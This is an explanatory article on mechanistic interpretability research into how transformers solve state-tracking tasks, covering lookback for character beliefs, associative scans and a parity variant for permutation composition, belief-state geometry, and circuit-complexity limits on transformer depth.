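# Algorithms transformers learn for sequence tasks: lookback, associative scans and belief updating

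## Background: sequence tasks and how an algorithm is found inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols), and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights until those predictions are good. Nobody specifies the procedure the network follows, so a correct answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by examining and altering a model's internal computations. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the field's forerunners include work from the 1990s, before the transformer, that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

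### Three tasks

The answer to a question often depends on a series of earlier events. Working out the current condition of something after a sequence of changes is called state tracking. Researchers have studied it and related tasks using quite different materials.

Some tasks use short stories. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) builds them from a template. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the cup contains. The prompt states that a character forms a belief only by acting or by watching someone act, so the right answer is "unknown". If the story also includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer is "coffee".

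Another task is reshuffling. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave models a sequence of rearrangements and asked for the final order. Take five objects in the order ABCDE. The first step swaps the first and fourth objects, which gives DBCAE. The next moves the third object to the end and shifts the two behind it forward, which gives DBAEC. In the opposite order, the same two steps give EBDAC, so a model cannot find the final order just by counting which steps occurred. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation, and computing the product of a sequence of permutations is known as the word problem.

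The last kind of input is a stream of symbols from a process whose state is hidden. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. Suppose an observer knows the rule but joins the stream at an unknown point, so that each state has probability 1/3, and the first symbol is a 1. The state that always emits 0 cannot have produced it. The state that always emits 1 would produce it with certainty, and the random state would produce it half the time, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/6, which normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The next symbol is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If it is another 1, it must be the random bit, and the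 observer then knows exactly which state the process is in.

The observer's changing set of probabilities is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the tokens seen so far. Any two observers who know the process and start from the same probabilities will compute the same belief state from the same tokens. A character's belief, such as Bob's, is a different concept. It is what a person in a story takes to be true, and it can be false or missing even when the reader knows the facts. Someone who has read the restaurant story can be certain that the cup holds coffee and that Bob doesn't know this. Terminology in the literature is not always consistent, and Prakash and colleagues sometimes use "belief state" for what a character believes.

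### The parts of a transformer

The first thing a transformer does with a token is to look up a vector for it, a list of numbers. From there on the model keeps one such vector at every position and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for this vector and a way of thinking about it that most later work has taken over. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads from it and adds something to it:

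vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because each layer adds its output to the vector, what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold different pieces of information in different directions, or subspaces, with little interference.

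Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key and a value at the current and every earlier position. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, then rescales, exponentiates and normalizes the results to give each position a weight, with the weights summing to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies another linear map and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the QK-circuit (the queries and keys), which determines which positions the head reads from, is separable from the OV-circuit (the values and output map), which determines what it copies from them.

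The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a feed-forward network that follows the attention heads in each layer. It works on each position separately, so it cannot fetch information from other positions, but it can compute nonlinear functions of the information the heads bring in. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had much less success understanding them.

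In a language model, attention is causal: each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the model can process all positions of a given text at once, one layer after another. This makes training fast, but it is an awkward fit for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Within a layer, a head at position 10 can read only what position 9 held before that layer. If a model updated the order of the five objects one rearrangement at a time, each update would therefore use up a layer. Li and colleagues describe this sequential algorithm as one of several candidates. The state after step n becomes available only at layer n, so a model with 32 layers would run out after about 32 steps. Other algorithms need fewer layers. An associative scan, for example, combines neighbouring updates in pairs and so doubles its span at each layer.

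Stories pose a different difficulty because the question comes at the end, so the vectors at the story's tokens cannot depend on it. Before reading the question, the model must have stored the information it will need where a later token can find it. The lookback does this using stored addresses.

### A historical example: the induction head

The induction head is the simplest learned algorithm that has been explained step by step. It continues a repeated pattern by raising the probability of B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found it in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in larger models.

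In a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in different layers together predict that "sat" comes next. At "sat", the earlier head attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the later head forms a query for "cat", which matches the key at "sat" because that key reflects the preceding token. The QK-circuit therefore directs attention to "sat", and the OV-circuit copies "sat" into the prediction. The later head depends on what the earlier one wrote, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models and none in one-layer models. This mechanism also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it is not a stored table of common word pairs.

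Olsson and colleagues went further and hypothesized that such heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as the context gets longer. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, experiments that switch a head off and measure the effect. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

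That claim has not held up in its broad form. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads output a compact encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads reduced it far more. Much of the conflict comes from how in-context learning was measured. Olsson and colleagues had compared the prediction error late in a text with the error early on, and on that measure induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models. The balance also depends on how a model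 is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports greater reliance on induction heads in models that add layers during training or reuse them. The description of induction heads as plain copiers has also needed correction, since *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit can blend evidence from exact and partial matches, much as older statistical language models did.

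The induction head remains the standard example of how two heads combine. It is not enough for the three tasks above, because it finds and repeats something already in the text, whereas the order DBAEC appears nowhere in the input.

### Probes and patching

The older way to test whether a model tracks the order of the objects is to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a quantity from the model's activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer to predict the current permutation from the residual stream, and tested the probes on sequences not used to train them. Shai and colleagues probed for a continuous quantity by fitting a linear regression from the residual stream to the belief state that an ideal observer would hold.

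A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple function can read, but not whether the model uses it. For example, the vector at a token may well encode that the text is in English, that the sentence is about a landmark and that the landmark is in Italy, but a given prediction may depend on only one of these.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a given activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with the saved one from the same place. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation at that place carries some information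 about the landmark that the rest of the model relies on. *PatchLens* (2026), in its guide for non-experts, also counts an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt for comparison, making three runs in total. Researchers repeat the patched run for many layers and positions to see where the effect appears.

The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can reveal. If we replaced the Louvre sentence with an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, but would give no information about landmarks.

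Li and colleagues measure the effect of a patch using the difference between the log-probabilities of the two candidate answers. They compare this difference in the two unpatched runs and report the fraction of the gap that the patch closes, so 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

The direction of patching also matters, a point Heimersheim and Nanda consider underrated. Patching an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs two components to answer correctly, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If each component can stand in for the other, restoring one is enough and corrupting one does no harm. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a component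 that is part of the mechanism.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Knowing where a network holds information, and that the information matters, is not enough to identify the algorithm. Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out as a general theory in *Causal Abstraction*, provides a way to test a hypothesis about it. The researcher writes the hypothesised algorithm as a small causal model with named variables and states which network activations correspond to each variable. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets a variable in the small model to the value it would have had on another input, and patches the matching activations in the network with those from that input. If the hypothesis is right, the model and the network give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do. According to *A Philosophical Introduction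 to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and an approximate one at anything lower.

An experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows how much can be learned from a well-chosen pair of inputs. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer is coffee. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink, so the right answer is tea. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, just before the answer, and patched it into the run on the original story.

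The expected output depends on what that vector holds. If it already holds the answer, the model should output "tea". If it holds a pointer, roughly "the drink mentioned first", the model should follow the pointer into the original story and output "beer". If it holds neither, the output should stay "coffee".

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Each hypothesis is therefore right at a different depth, and the model apparently replaces the pointer with the answer in between. "Tea" alone would be weak evidence, since near the top of the network the last token's vector has to contain whatever determines the output. "Beer" is much stronger evidence because it is the right answer to neither prompt. A probe on the middle layers might have found that the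 vector encodes "first" or "second", but could not have shown that the model uses this information.

These methods need a hypothesis to test, and a high score does not rule out every other algorithm. Evidence about how transformers handle sequence tasks therefore comes from three sources: proofs about what a network with a given number of layers can compute, models that researchers train on synthetic data whose true state they know at every step, and interventions in pretrained language models.

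## Theory: what a transformer can compute with a given number of layers

In the word problem, a model reads a sequence of permutations a0, a1, a2, ... and after each one outputs the product of all the permutations so far, written left to right in the order they are applied. The permutations of n objects form the symmetric group Sn, which has 6 members for three objects and 120 for five. A product of permutations is itself a permutation, so a network can multiply later permutations together before it has the product of the earlier ones.

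### Three algorithms

The sequential algorithm needs a layer for every permutation. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), a transformer can use fewer layers when a series of updates composes into a simpler one-step function.

The associative scan relies on the fact that multiplication of permutations is associative, so a0a1a2a3 equals (a0a1)(a2a3). For eight permutations, a0 to a7, the scan takes three layers. In layer 1, every position fetches the permutation just before its own and multiplies the two, so position 7, the last one, now holds a6a7. In layer 2, every position reads from two places back. Position 5 already holds a4a5, so position 7 obtains a4a5a6a7. In layer 3, position 7 reads from four places back, where position 3 holds a0a1a2a3, and obtains the full product. The table shows all eight positions, with a4–a7 standing for a4a5a6a7.

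| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 | a7 |
| 1 | a0 | a0–a1 | a1–a2 | a2–a3 | a3–a4 | a4–a5 | a5–a6 | a6–a7 |
| 2 | a0 | a0–a1 | a0–a2 | a0–a3 | a1–a4 | a2–a5 | a3–a6 | a4–a7 |
| 3 | a0 | a0–a1 | a0–a2 | a0–a3 | a0–a4 | a0–a5 | a0–a6 | a0–a7 |

In general, position t after layer l holds the product of the last 2^l permutations, counting its own, or of all of them if there are fewer. The rule for each layer is:

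position t after layer l = (position t − 2^(l−1) after layer l−1) × (position t after layer l−1)

A sequence of n permutations therefore needs log2 n layers, rounded up, which is 3 for eight permutations, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. Before layer 3, position 7 holds the product a4a5a6a7 rather than a state. This product is a rule for getting from the order after a3 to the order after a7, whatever the order after a3 is.

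The parallel algorithm uses the same number of layers for sequences of any length, but it exists only for some groups. The easiest case is two objects that either swap or stay put at each step, because their final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer is enough for this. An attention head that gives equal weight to all positions so far adds up the swaps, and the MLP determines whether the total is odd or even.

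With three objects, the order of the steps matters, but Li and colleagues note that parity and a count modulo 3 still suffice. Every permutation of three objects can be written as some number of rotations (moving the first object to the end), followed by either one swap of the last two objects or no swap. A swap followed by a rotation has the same effect as a backward rotation followed by a swap (both turn ABC into CBA), so we can move every swap to the end of the sequence if we reverse a rotation each time a swap moves past it. A rotation therefore counts as +1 if an even number of swaps came before it and as −1 if an odd number did. The sum of these values modulo 3 and the parity of the number of swaps determine the final order.

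For example, in the sequence rotate, swap, rotate, the two rotations count as +1 and −1 and cancel. One swap remains, so ABC should end up as ACB. Applying the steps one at a time gives BCA, BAC and then ACB, as predicted. A transformer can do this calculation in a fixed number of layers by first finding the parity of the swaps at every position, then using it to set the signs, and then adding up the rotations.

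### Circuit classes and Barrington's theorem

Whether five objects allow a similar solution is a question in circuit complexity, which models parallel computation as a network of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length. These gates accept any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which let a single layer count. In NC1, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains TC0, and most theorists expect it to be larger, but nobody has proved this.

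*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates the standard result that a circuit family in TC0 can compute one forward pass of a transformer if the number of layers is fixed and the precision grows at most logarithmically with input length.

The word problem on S5 is probably outside TC0, by a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) states the theorem this way: the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete. That is, a simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into such a word problem, so a constant-depth solution for S5 would put all of NC1 in TC0.

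A group is solvable if we can break it down in stages into commutative groups, where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. S3 breaks down into a parity and a count modulo 3, and S4 is also solvable. In S5, we can split off the parity, which a constant-depth circuit can compute, and this reduces the candidates from 120 to 60. The 60 even permutations form the group A5. A5 isn't commutative and can't be broken down further, so S5 isn't solvable.

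Barrington's proof builds logic gates out of permutations. The identity, which moves nothing, stands for "false", and the permutations p and q stand for "true" on two different inputs. The product p q p⁻¹ q⁻¹ then works as an AND gate. If either input is false, the other input's permutation cancels with its inverse and the product is the identity. If both are true, the product differs from the identity whenever p and q do not commute. In S5, we can choose p and q so that p, q and the product each move the five objects round in a single ring, which lets the output of one gate serve as the input of the next. A circuit of depth d becomes a product of about 4^d permutations, which is polynomial in the input length when d is logarithmic. In a solvable group, nesting such products always gives the identity after a fixed number of levels, so deep circuits cannot be built this way.

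### Shortcuts and logarithmic depth

Liu and colleagues proved their results for semiautomata, machines with a finite set of states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and input. The word problem is one example. They define a shortcut as a family of transformers whose depth grows more slowly than the input length T. They also want the width to grow at most polynomially, because a wide enough network could memorize every sequence.

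Liu and colleagues show that every semiautomaton has a scan whose depth is proportional to log T. The size of the scan's vectors is proportional to the number of states, and the width of its MLPs is proportional to the square of that number. For solvable semiautomata, they also construct shortcuts of constant depth. They use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 to break each machine down into modular counters and memory units that a new input can overwrite, connected so that each feeds into the next.

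A constant depth can still be large. For a machine with |Q| states, the depth bound is of order |Q|² log |Q|. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 93 layers for six states, compared with 10 for a scan over a thousand steps. The width bound is far larger, and part of it grows with the sequence length T because the MLPs have to store the remainder for every possible count. However, some machines need far fewer layers. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, two layers are enough for any number of positions, because attention can find the last time the walker hit a wall.

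If TC0 and NC1 are different, no constant-depth transformer with polynomial width and logarithmic precision can simulate non-solvable semiautomata such as S5 on long inputs, and the logarithmic-depth scan is the best possible in general.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, objected that standard transformers might not be able to run this scan. Its weights change with the length of the input, and by their reading it leaves out residual connections and needs unusual positional encodings (Liu and colleagues call theirs "fairly standard"). They proved a version that avoids all three problems. It repeats an eight-layer block log2 n times, rounded up, then applies nine final layers, with the same weights for every input length. Much of the block is used to compute whether a position takes part in the current round, which requires division with remainder. Their model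 still idealizes attention by splitting all its weight evenly among the highest-scoring positions. It also adds a learned mask that selects which parts of the residual stream a layer reads, and assumes at least logarithmic precision.

If the weights may differ between layers and input lengths, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. This guarantees that a 32-layer model can handle 64 permutations, only twice as many as the sequential algorithm, and that an 80-layer model can handle 262,144, compared with 80 for the sequential algorithm. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round the logarithm.) Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because a fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input. Writing out a logarithmic number of intermediate steps is not enough either.

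Two papers from 2026 refine these results. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) achieves logarithmic depth with ordinary softmax attention and low-precision numbers, but the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. When Liu and colleagues converted their construction to softmax, the vectors stayed the same size, but the query and key weights had to grow slightly faster than the input length.

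*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and the same idealized attention can solve exactly those word problems that are solvable in the algebraic sense. Earlier work had shown that they could solve no others. The paper adds a construction for each solvable problem in which a single model works at every length. These constructions use one layer for an overwritable memory unit and eight for a counter modulo a prime.

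What a transformer can compute depends on its precision as well as its depth. Softmax transformers cannot compute parity at every input length if the number of bits is fixed or grows only inside the attention sum. The one-layer parity network can because its precision and MLP size grow with input length.

The claim of exactness still depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. An unreleased OpenAI model produced a large collection of results in complexity theory in October 2026, but none of the titles in the catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026) is about whether these two classes differ.

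### Whether training finds these solutions

All of these theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training might never reach them, or might reach weights that do something else. Liu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 inputs from 19 semiautomata. For every semiautomaton, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. Memorization cannot explain this, since the models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it continued.

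High accuracy does not show which algorithm a network has learned, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that their networks had learned the constructions in the proofs. They did find attention heads that locate the nearest wall in the walker task, much as in the two-layer construction. On parity, models trained on sequences with equal shares of swaps and non-swaps became less accurate when those shares changed, and did badly on numbers of swaps that were rare in training. A network that counts the swaps and then looks up whether the count is odd would fail in the same way. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

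Merrill and Sabharwal tested the predicted growth in depth by training transformers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each model they recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%, and kept the best run for each size. The number of layers d needed to reach length n followed d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8, with an r² of 0.93. By this formula, 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of the 6-layer model from 512 to 1,024 raises the length only from 23 to 30.

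Merrill and Sabharwal describe the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling as comparable to the 4 in their proof, though slightly less efficient. The constant term, however, is smaller for the trained models than in the proof. With 24 layers, the construction guarantees only 16 permutations, far fewer than the models managed, although the guarantee is for perfect accuracy on every sequence. The models evidently did not just reproduce the construction. The logarithmic trend is good evidence that they use a procedure whose span grows exponentially with depth, but it doesn't show whether that procedure is a scan over pairs.

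Other experiments show that trained models can fall short of what is theoretically possible. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) also found that transformers handled longer A5 sequences as depth rose from 1 to 8 layers. However, some of the deeper models in its comparison, which included other architectures, did worse than shallower ones, and the paper doesn't settle why. In the experiments of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, transformers failed to learn the hardest class of problems, which includes S5, even at the lengths used in training. They also failed to generalize to longer sequences on the easiest class, where each variable receives a value only once. The second failure is stronger evidence that training falls short, because even a fixed-precision transformer can solve those problems at any length.

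One open question listed in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) is when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or pairwise composition. Li and colleagues examined the internals of models trained to compose permutations and found that they had learned a scan, with or without a separate parity computation, even for S3, which has a constant-depth solution.

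## Models trained to compose permutations: the associative scan and its parity variant

Li and colleagues trained language models until they could solve the word problem, then examined their internal computations. For each of S3 and S5, they generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, trained on 90 percent of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, a small open model already trained to predict ordinary text. Others use different sizes of Pythia, models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, or networks of either design with random starting weights.

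At every position, the model must output the state, which is the product of the permutations so far, and the training loss sums the errors at all 100 positions. The model never receives its earlier answers as input, so it must compute each answer in a single pass through the layers. Li and colleagues trained for 20 epochs in batches of 128, or about 140,000 updates.

Pythia-160M has 12 layers, too few to apply the 100 permutations one per layer but more than the seven a scan needs. On S3 the model could also use the constant-depth solution, and on either group it could have learned heuristics that happen to work at this length.

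### The signature of each algorithm

Before looking at the trained models, Li and colleagues predicted the results of two kinds of measurement for each candidate algorithm. They call the predicted pattern of results the algorithm's signature.

One measurement, prefix patching, uses two sequences that differ only in their first permutation, a0. The experimenter runs the model on the altered sequence, replaces the residual stream at a chosen layer for every position up to t with the vectors from the original sequence, and then checks whether the answer at the last position returns to the original one. The two runs differ only in what depends on a0, so the patch can restore the original answer only if the prefix contains the information about a0 that the answer still depends on.

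In a scan over eight permutations, information about a0 moves along a fixed route to position 7. Before layer 1, only position 0 holds a0, so patching that position is enough. After layer 1, the route runs through position 1, which holds a0a1. Position 0 still holds a0, but no later step on the route uses it, so patching position 0 alone has no effect. After layer 2, the route runs through position 3, which holds a0a1a2a3, and after layer 3 the information has reached position 7. The shortest prefix that works is therefore 1, 2, 4 and then 8 positions long. The prefixes that have no effect grow exponentially with depth, whereas with the sequential algorithm they would grow by one position per layer.

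The other measurement uses linear probes on each layer, one for the state and one for its parity. After layer l of a scan, the state probe should succeed at the first 2^l positions. In a sequence of 100, that is 8 positions after layer 3 and 64 after layer 6, compared with about 3 and 6 for the sequential algorithm.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
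|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Accuracy rises linearly with depth | Rises with the state probe, or stays at chance |
| Parallel (S3 only) | One position up to a fixed layer, then the whole sequence | Perfect from a fixed layer on | Perfect from a fixed layer on |
| Associative scan | Doubles with each layer | Rises exponentially | Rises with the state probe, or stays at chance |
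| Parity-associative | Doubles, but often restores everything except the parity | Rises exponentially | Perfect from a fixed early layer on |

### The parity-associative algorithm

Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for the algorithm in the last row. At every position, it keeps two registers, which are separate parts of the residual stream. One, ε, holds the parity of the state. The other, κ, holds the rest of the information needed to identify the state, which they call the parity complement. The algorithm runs as follows.

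1. Early layers count the odd permutations up to each position and store in ε whether the count is even or odd. At the start, κ is just the permutation at that position.
2. Each following layer leaves ε as it is and combines κ with the κ from further back, at distances that double as in the ordinary scan: κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2^(l−1), l−1), κ(t, l−1)).
3. Once κ covers the sequence back to its beginning, the two registers together determine the state.

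Knowing the parity halves the number of candidate states. That leaves only three in S3, but in S5 κ must still distinguish among 60.

The weakest part of this description is the function "comp", which Li and colleagues admit they left vague. Different runs seem to represent the complement in different ways, and the computation looks brittle, perhaps partly memorized. At least for S3, comp can't work on the two complements alone, because the direction of a rotation depends on the parity of the swaps before it. It is also odd that an S3 model would go on to scan at all, since knowing the parity at every position already lets it use the constant-depth solution.

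The two registers explain the patching signature. If the original and altered a0 have the same parity, ε is identical in both runs and only κ differs, so the pattern looks like that of an ordinary scan. If the parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong ε in every layer after the parity computation. A patch that covers the correct prefix then repairs κ but not ε, so the model outputs an answer that fits the complement but has the wrong parity. Averaging over many pairs of sequences produces a middle region where the patch restores accuracy only halfway.

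### Two kinds of trained model

On both S3 and S5, the trained models fell into two groups. In one group, the patching results matched the associative scan. In the other, the halfway region appeared, and the wrong answers inside it had the wrong parity, as the parity-associative algorithm predicts. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different groups.

The most convincing result comes from splitting the pairs by parity. When the original and altered sequences had final states of the same parity, both groups of models showed the same exponential curve. When the parities differed, the scan models still did, but the parity-associative models showed something close to the parallel pattern, with the parity settled at around layers 3 to 5. The same layers of the same network gave different patterns depending only on whether the alteration had changed the parity,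 which is hard to explain unless the network handles parity separately from the rest of the state.

Li and colleagues also set vectors to zero, which deletes information instead of substituting it. In later layers, they could delete longer stretches just before the last position without changing the answer, because the last position had already absorbed that information. Deleting a single position in an early layer greatly disrupted the answer. In later layers, the positions that mattered were further apart, and near the output no single position mattered.

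The probes sorted every model into the same group as the patches did. In all the models, the state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. A linear probe could read the parity from early or middle layers of the parity-associative models, well before the state, but in the scan models it could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all. A further test, on S3 sequences of 5 to 100 permutations, examined the parity-associative models between the layers where parity and state become readable. From about the second layer on, the probe gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if the parity has already ruled out three of the six states.

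The parity-associative models apparently find parity by counting odd permutations, since the parity is available at about the same early depth for short and long sequences. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes how a network could instead find it with a separate scan, first for pairs, then for groups of four, and so on. The models' attention heads are further evidence of counting. To count odd permutations, a head should attend to them and ignore the even ones, and Li and colleagues found such parity heads. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. In the parity-associative models, the best heads scored 90 percent on S3 and 84 percent on S5, and were in the first four layers. No head in the scan models scored above 6 percent. Some parity heads cover only part of the sequence,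 such as its middle or end, so the count seems to be divided among several heads.

In September 2026, Kozachinskiy and Steifer proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity and that two are enough. Their assumptions are more realistic than those behind the one-layer network of Liu and colleagues.

Attention in the scan models looked different. When Li and colleagues kept only the strongest links and traced them back from the final position, the links resembled a tree, with each successive layer covering a wider stretch of the sequence and using positions further apart. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, which they suspect come from several overlapping trees. That would make sense, since every position has to produce its own answer and each answer has its own tree.

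In the last layers of the parity-associative models trained on S3, the vectors for the six states form a triangular prism. The three even states are the corners of one triangular face and the three odd states are the corners of the other, so the long axis of the prism encodes parity. Each edge along that axis joins an even state to an odd one, and which of the three edges a state lies on encodes the complement. All the parity-associative S3 models that Li and colleagues examined had this shape, but they paired the states differently. One possible pairing joins orders that differ by a swap of the first two objects. Each pairing may correspond to a different choice of basic moves from which the network builds all the others.

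The S5 results were less tidy. In the one model plotted, even and odd states again mirrored each other, but the 120 states formed four clusters by the first object's final position, with two of the five possible positions sharing a cluster. Three dimensions can't separate the states within each cluster, and what the network does with the rest of the complement is unknown.

In each case, the evidence is that the models show a pattern the algorithm predicts. Li and colleagues write that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient, and that the exact mechanism is probably more complicated and depends on features of the input that their algorithms leave out. The experiments can still rule out the sequential algorithm and the fully parallel one, because both predict patterns that no model showed.

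### Learning and generalization

Scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. In both groups, accuracy held up to about the training length and then fell steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which it dropped below 98 percent, for both the state and its parity. The two cutoffs coincided in scan models, but in parity-associative models the parity cutoff came later, so at some lengths these models still tracked reliably whether the order was even or odd, but not the order itself.

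The two types of model also differed during training. In the scan models, accuracy on states and parities improved together and gradually spread to longer sequences. The parity-associative models first learned the parity over the full 100 positions, and only then began to extend their accuracy on states. They also tended to converge more slowly and to a higher loss. Because these differences appear early in training, Li and colleagues classified the models for most comparisons after 10,000 updates, using their accuracy at different lengths, without waiting for the full patching and probing signatures.

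There is a theoretical reason to expect models to learn parity first. *Sequential Group Composition* proves that simple two-layer networks that start from very small weights learn a group's multiplication in stages. Each stage adds one irreducible representation, a basic component of the group's mathematical structure, and the statistics of the input encoding determine the order. Parity is the simplest of these components apart from the trivial one. However, the proof doesn't cover transformers or explain why some of them never go through a parity stage.

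Li and colleagues also trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally all 100. They hoped that starting with short sequences, where parity helps less, would push models towards the scan, but only two models learned it and the other three learned the parity variant. The difference was visible after training on 25 permutations, when all five models were perfect at that length but only the two scan models could handle 50.

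### What determines which algorithm a model learns

The order of the data alone can determine which algorithm a model learns, so Li and colleagues compared how often models learned each one across as many as 12 data orderings. Model size made little difference, but architecture and starting weights mattered much more. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining on text. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they were pretrained and the parity variant if they started from random weights. The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode position and whether attention and MLP run in parallel or in sequence, and the comparison doesn't isolate which difference is responsible.

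Since pretraining on text changed the outcome for Pythia, Li and colleagues looked for a smaller task with the same effect. They generated documents of 100 tokens, each token one of the six S3 permutations. A topic model chose the tokens. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic strongly favoured one or two permutations. In one topic, a single permutation made up 94 percent of the tokens. Randomly initialized models first learned to predict the next token in these documents and then trained on the S3 word problem. They always learned the scan, and a different set of topics gave the same result. When the documents were uniformly random instead, the proportions of models learning the scan and its parity variant were the same as without pretraining, so the effect comes from the statistics of the documents and not from next-token training itself.

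It is unclear why training on topics favours the scan. To guess a document's topic, a model only has to count how often each token has occurred, so one might expect this training to favour parity.

Steering models toward the parity variant was easier to plan. Li and colleagues first trained models to output only the parity of the state, then switched to the state itself. GPT-2 and Pythia models with random starting weights then learned the parity variant, though Pythia with random weights tends to do so anyway. Pretrained Pythia is stronger evidence because it normally learns the scan, and the parity curriculum consistently switched it to the parity variant. An extra loss term that trained an early layer to make the parity linearly readable had the same effect on S3. The resulting models usually generalized better if this layer also had to keep the current permutation readable, which suggests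 that part of the variant's weakness comes from early layers losing information that the later scan needs.

In *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), an MIT news article about the research, Belinda Li concludes that models that adopt a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanism and generalize worse. The parity curriculum supports this directly, because the only change was that models learned the heuristic first.

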